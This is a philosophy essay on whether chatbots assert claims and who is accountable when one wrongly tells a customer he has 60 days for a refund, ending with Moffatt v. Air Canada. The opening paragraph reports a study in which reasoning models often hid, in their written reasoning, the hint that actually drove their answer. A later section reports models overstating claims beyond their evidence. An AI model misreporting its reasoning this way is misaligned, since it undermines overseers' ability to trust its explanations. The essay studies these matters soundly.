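In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasons were the ones that drove their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

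The models may still be able to give reasons in the sense that matters for assertion. A sales assistant may know the 30-day returns limit by heart and still point to the notice on the wall when a customer asks how she knows. The notice supports her claim even though she wasn't thinking of it. Similarly, Leo needs a reason that is true and supports what the chatbot told him. If the chatbot cites a clause of the returns policy that doesn't exist, it has failed to defend its claim, however it produced the answer. How a model produced an answer matters more to someone who wants to predict its other answers. If the shop changes the notice and the sales assistant goes on saying "30 days", her customers will learn that she wasn't relying on the notice.

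A speaker can also claim more than her reasons support. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compares two claims about lack of sleep. One is that some studies suggest it may impair one kind of memory. The other begins "Without question" and lists several kinds of damage to every part of our thinking. On Brandom's account, a reader who accepts the stronger claim will reason from a premise the writer wasn't entitled to supply.

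Bakhshi looked for this kind of overstatement in 225 argumentative texts. Experts wrote 75 of them and non-experts another 75, all before ChatGPT's release. Four models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) produced the other 75, on questions taken from the experts' topics. Bakhshi counted the rhetorical devices in each text and two kinds of cautious language. One kind ties a claim to evidence or limits it, such as "some studies suggest". The other only sounds cautious, without making clear what is uncertain or why.

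The models used lists of three nearly twice as often as the experts did, and empty hedges about twice as often as the human writers did. The models also scored significantly higher than either group of people on a measure of how far a text's rhetoric exceeded its evidence (p < 0.001).

However, the prompts told the models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty. The human writers did not have those instructions, which might account for some of the cautious phrases. The study also measured style, not whether the strongly worded claims were false. The chatbot's statement "You can return the coat within 60 days" contains no rhetoric but still claims more than the chatbot was entitled to.

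### Whether a mistake costs the chatbot anything

The last question on the list, whether the speaker can be penalized, is the hardest for chatbots. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a machine could make assertions if its outputs had the function of describing how things are and the people who interact with it could sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, because the function of its outputs is only to be probable. A model that developers have also tuned for correctness may meet it. But they think nobody can sanction even a tuned model, so they deny that it asserts anything.

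According to Williams and Bayne, Butlin and Viebahn think that sanctions require that people keep track of how credible the speaker is, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People do keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and tuning on human ratings may make a model sensitive to that in a way. But losing credibility can be bad only for something that has interests. To have interests, a model would probably have to be conscious, or to care about something in itself or its surroundings, and Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current models meet either condition.

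Their best argument for requiring interests uses a thermometer with a feedback button. Users press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds to their judgments, yet it doesn't seem to assert that the room is at 20 degrees. Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer also can't defend a reading, explain it, or switch between telling a story and answering a question. If an engineer added all of these abilities, they say, it would be less obvious that the device asserted nothing. This is a good reply, because the thermometer lacks too many other things for the example to show that interests are what is missing.

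Brandom's own sanction, the loss of authority, is milder, and it doesn't require the asserter to mind. A dying man with no more use for his reputation can still assert that he buried the money under the shed. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that things can still go badly for him, whereas nothing has ever gone badly for a chatbot. They could also point out that losing people's trust isn't enough to show that something was an asserter, since people stop trusting a broken clock, which never asserted anything. Brandom has to say that the man had authority to lose and the clock had only reliability, and he can explain that difference only with his account of norms.

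### Halfway to asserting

Williams and Bayne conclude instead from the chatbot's mixed results that chatbots are *proto-asserters*, as toddlers are. When someone asks a toddler what she did today and she says "Zoo!", she seems to be doing something like what her older brother does when he says that they went to the zoo. But she may only partly understand the word, she has little idea of what her listener knows, and she doesn't care about her credibility. Williams and Bayne call her a proto-asserter, as one might call a child who manages a few unsteady steps a proto-walker. They think that chatbots have a different mixture of abilities, and that toddlers are plausibly closer to full assertion.

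Williams and Bayne's best argument is that each thing an asserter needs seems to come in degrees. Critics say, for example, that chatbots have no beliefs and so can be neither sincere nor insincere. Williams and Bayne cite a 2024 study by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of activity in two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting this activity in one direction made the models treat false statements as true, and shifting it in the other direction did the reverse. The patterns therefore functioned partly as beliefs do, even if they weren't beliefs.

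Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object that asserting is like promising or betting, which nobody does "to some degree". The objection has some force in Leo's case, since half an assertion wouldn't entitle him to half a refund. But Mia's abilities could grow gradually even if each of her commitments either held or didn't, and the same could be true of a chatbot. If so, "proto-asserter" may be a good description of what the chatbot can do without establishing whether anyone was committed to the 60 days.

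Sambrotta rejects the comparison with toddlers because he thinks chatbots respond only to statistical norms and don't even partly grasp the norms of inference. That is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which models drew out the consequences of a newly learnt claim. A better objection is that a toddler's parents, like Mia's, already treat her as someone who will have to answer for what she says, whereas a shop doesn't treat its chatbot that way.

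### Speaking for the shop

Perhaps the shop itself told Leo that he had 60 days. In "Artificial Speech and Its Authors" (2013), Philip Nickel compares a talking machine with an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her for a bag of flour. She says the words, but her father makes the request and has to answer for it. Nickel calls it absurd to hold a computer accountable for an assertion, and concludes that the responsibility lies with persons or companies, or with nobody. Green and Michel's "What Might Machines Mean?" (2022) gives the example of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses what the system produces.

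This account fits the shop's case, because the shop put the chatbot on its website to tell customers about its rules. It can fit users too. If Leo asks a chatbot to draft a complaint and then sends the letter under his own name, he makes the claims in it. But when a student asks a general-purpose chatbot for the capital of Chad, the chatbot doesn't seem to be speaking for anyone. Nobody at the company behind the chatbot has considered the answer, and the student isn't asserting it to herself.

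Butlin and Viebahn raise a further problem, as do Williams and Bayne. Someone who reads out another person's script only passes on that person's assertion. A spokesman who may choose his own words makes assertions himself, about what his employer thinks, so he has to meet the usual requirements for assertion. The chatbot doesn't seem to fit either description, because nobody at the shop wrote "60 days" and it is doubtful that the chatbot meets those requirements.

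However, the shop can't escape in this way. A sales assistant who misremembers the limit may bind the shop to a claim that nobody in charge had heard of, because the shop authorized her in advance to answer such questions. The shop could authorize a chatbot in the same way without necessarily making it an asserter.

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr accepts that people often deal with a company through a machine. If someone orders chocolate through a voice assistant and gets socks, the company owes the apology, not the assistant. But he thinks this account fails for an assistant that keeps learning from its user. In his example, a man tells such an assistant to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. The company's technicians find no fault and tell him the device is still learning. A promise creates an obligation to the person who receives it, and the man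 would expect someone to owe him an explanation in the same way, yet neither the company nor its engineers seem to. Löhr calls this a "speech act responsibility gap". He argues that we must either extend the idea of responsibility to chatbots or admit that we have no words for what they do, and he prefers to extend it.

That choice seems too narrow. People say that the fuel gauge told them they had enough petrol, and they understand one another without treating the gauge as committed to a claim. "It is still learning" is also the company's description of its own product, and customers and lawmakers need not accept it as an excuse. But Löhr has shown that a company can be answerable for a device without having made every claim that the device produces. For example, if an assistant gets the weather wrong one morning, it would be odd to say that the company had told its customer that the sun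 was shining.

### Pretending, simulating and caring

If neither the chatbot nor anyone behind it asserts the answer about Chad, we need to explain why the exchange looks like a conversation. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) thinks that people treat chatbots as props in a game of make-believe. If an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience will imagine a dagger, whatever the farmer who grew the banana intended. Similarly, users imagine that a chatbot is a character telling them things. Mallory holds that the outputs have no literal meaning, only meaning within the game, but someone could grant them a literal meaning and still accept his view of their force.

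In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought people who reacted this way were deluded. Mallory finds it more likely that she was imagining a listener while knowing there wasn't one.

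People can also use pretence to learn facts. Someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where a real town is by imagining Italy as a boot. Leo might similarly learn the shop's real rule by imagining that someone is telling him about it. This explains how he can gain knowledge when the chatbot is right. But when it is wrong, he won't accept that it was only a game, because he has spent real money. The best reply would be that a false answer is like a badly drawn map, but then Leo should complain to whoever supplied the map, which is the shop.

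Williams and Bayne object that, on Mallory's view, a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop. His view does seem to underrate a system that can explain an answer and take it back. But Mallory intends his theory only for the chatbots that existed when he wrote, and he allows that later ones might really speak.

Sambrotta accepts much of this view and calls the outputs "degenerate speech acts". He relies on Austin's idea that a speech act succeeds only under certain conditions. If a guest at a wedding reads out the registrar's part as a joke, the words are right but nobody gets married. On Sambrotta's account, a chatbot's answer has the form of an assertion, but nobody is there to take on the commitment. This explains why the answer resembles an assertion and why it isn't one. But the explanation works only if the chatbot can't take on a commitment. That is the point in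 dispute, and Sambrotta's argument for it depends on his claim about statistical norms. Leo also can't use the new label to work out whether the shop has to pay.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, looks for the missing element in how speakers treat one another. When someone asks a stranger for directions and gets them, the stranger has taken the trouble to get things right for the person asking. Almotahari calls this attitude *discursive respect*. To have it is to be disposed to give proper weight to the other person's goal when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. His argument runs roughly like this:

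1. Cooperative speakers have discursive respect for one another.
2. If one participant in a joint activity has such respect for another, the other owes respect in return. Otherwise the other would be "mooching", or taking the benefit of cooperation without contributing.
3. People don't owe current language models this respect.
4. So the models don't have it for people, and they aren't cooperative speakers.
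5. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do in the best cases, which requires the ability to cooperate.
6. So current language models don't make assertions.

Almotahari's argument is meant to answer people who think the speaker's attitudes make no difference to the hearer. They say a recorded airport announcement informs passengers just as well as a live one. Almotahari replies that even if both announcements convey the facts, they do so in different ways, because only a person can give her word.

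One difficulty is that the argument assumes its third premise before examining the models. Someone who thought that a model did give proper weight to Leo's goals could reverse the argument and conclude that Leo owed it something. A more serious problem is that people assert things without respecting their hearers. A bored sales assistant who can't wait for Leo to leave may still tell him that he has 60 days, and she has still committed herself. Almotahari can say that her assertion falls short of the best cases, and he admits that his use of "assertion" is partly a decision about terminology. But then a model that lacks respect might still make claims in the same ordinary way as the bored assistant.

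### Standing as something that people confer

All of these accounts depend on some ability or attitude that the model has or lacks. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that having a commitment instead means occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and that no test of the model's behaviour could show that it occupies one. Fenoglio calls communication between people and models one-sided, because only the person who receives an output enforces standards of correctness, only people are accountable, and an output counts for something only if people take it up. A more capable model would make mistakes about this more serious, but it wouldn't change who was accountable.

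This naturally extends Brandom's comparison with the man who took the queen's shilling, since nothing about the man himself made him a soldier. It also explains why good performance on the first four questions doesn't settle the matter. But the one-sidedness is less clear than it seems. Suppose Leo types his order number and the chatbot replies that he has left out a digit. The chatbot now seems to be holding Leo to a standard. Fenoglio could say that the correction doesn't count unless Leo accepts it. But a sales assistant's correction may also have no effect if Leo ignores it, and she is still a full participant.

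If people confer standing, they could presumably confer it on a machine, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could do so. The claim that a model's abilities make no difference is too strong, because abilities might give people good reason to confer standing on some machines and not others. It would be pointless to enlist a man who could not hear an order. It would be similarly pointless to hold a thermometer to its readings, but there would be more point in holding a chatbot to what it told Leo.

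Leighton tries to make the dispute less important by distinguishing between responding to norms and owning them. Speakers respond to norms when they adjust what they say after a correction, and they own norms when they treat their claims as commitments for which others can hold them to account. He thinks chatbots respond to norms but don't own them. If a model outputs "The capital of France is Paris", people can infer that Paris is in France, rule out Lyon as the capital and correct the model if it makes a mistake. He thinks most parties to the dispute agree about these facts, and disagree because each theory of meaning adds a further requirement, such as the right intentions or causal links. So he asks in what senses, and for what purposes, models take part in language, instead of asking whether they really speak.

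This works well for explaining how people use chatbots to find things out. It helps less with the refund, because Leo wants to know who has to answer for the claim about the 60 days. Leighton has answered part of that question by saying that the model doesn't. If an assertion is a claim that its speaker has to answer for, as Brandom thinks, then this answer implies that the model asserts nothing, which is more than a choice of theory.

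### Who owes Leo an answer?

Applied to Leo's case, the accounts give these results:

| Account | Who is committed to the 60 days |
|---|---|
| Assertion requires sanctions | Not the chatbot, since it has nothing to lose |
| Proto-assertion | The chatbot has some of what commitment requires, but the shop's position is left open |
| Proxy | The shop |
| Make-believe | An imaginary character, and only within the game |
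| Degenerate speech act | Nobody, because no speaker took on the commitment |
| Assertion requires respect | Not the chatbot, since it can't give its word |
| One-sided communication | Only people and their institutions could be, such as the shop |
| Responding to norms without owning them | Not the chatbot, though its answer can still play a part in people's reasoning |

None of these accounts makes the chatbot fully committed, and they differ mostly on whether anyone else made the claim. But the shop could owe Leo his money even if nobody asserted anything. Similarly, if a warehouse machine prints the wrong price on a label, customers may reasonably expect the shop to put things right without anyone having to decide whether the label was an assertion.

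A tribunal in Canada has decided a similar case. In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. According to its reply, he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page on the airline's website, which stated that the reduction wasn't available after the journey. Air Canada refused to pay him the difference.

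In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, including what the chatbot provided.

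The ruling fits the proxy account, since the tribunal treated the false answer as the airline's own representation. It also fits the comparison with the price label, because the tribunal saw no difference in principle between a chatbot's answer and a fixed page of text. It counts most clearly against the suggestion that a company can avoid responsibility by treating its chatbot as a separate speaker. It doesn't settle the philosophical dispute, because a legal system can make someone pay for a false statement without deciding who asserted it.

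### Memory, liability and the identity of the speaker

Suppose Leo returns to the shop's website on day 45 and starts a new conversation. If the chatbot has no record of the old one, he can't ask it to defend what it said, and it can withdraw the claim only by accepting his report of it. With persistent memory, the chatbot could keep much better track of what it had said. It could find the earlier answer, admit that it was wrong and perhaps contact Leo before he relied on it. Its apologies would also mean more if it stopped repeating the error. For Williams and Bayne, this would presumably bring it closer to full assertion. It wouldn't change Butlin and Viebahn's verdict unless the chatbot also had something to lose.

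Lawmakers could require shops to honour whatever their chatbots told customers. Shops would then have to pay for their chatbots' mistakes, which would give them a strong reason to make the chatbots accurate. That would strengthen the case for regarding the shop as the speaker. Lawmakers might instead give a chatbot its own fund and require it to compensate people it misled. On Fenoglio's view, that might be a first step towards giving the chatbot a position in the practice. Butlin and Viebahn would ask whether an empty fund was bad for the chatbot or only for the people who had paid into it.

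We would also need to know what the chatbot *is*, because a commitment has to belong to something that can later defend or withdraw the claim. One candidate is the underlying model. The same model may be talking to thousands of customers at once, some of whom it has told "30 days" and others "60 days". A person who gave both answers would have to reconcile them, but nothing in the model has to. If the model apologizes to Leo, the apology doesn't reach anyone else, and the model doesn't change unless someone retrains it, whereas Ann could withdraw "It's scarlet" once and for all.

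A single conversation is a more coherent candidate for the speaker. It has its own record of what was said, and a user can point to a contradiction within it. But it usually ends within minutes, so on day 45 Leo can no longer hold the conversation in which he got his answer responsible for it. If memory connected all of his conversations, he would have something more like a single speaker that he could hold responsible for what it had said. Another customer's chatbot would then count as a different speaker, even if it ran on the same model and gave the same false answer.

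The shop outlasts any conversation, and it can change its chatbot's instructions, write to everyone who received the wrong rule and pay Leo back. It is therefore the obvious candidate for the party committed by a claim about its own refunds. It is a much less natural candidate for the chatbot's other claims. If Leo had also asked whether wool shrinks in the wash, the shop might still have to answer for a wrong reply, since it sells coats. But if he had asked for the capital of Chad and got the wrong city, it is hard to see who would have broken a commitment to him.
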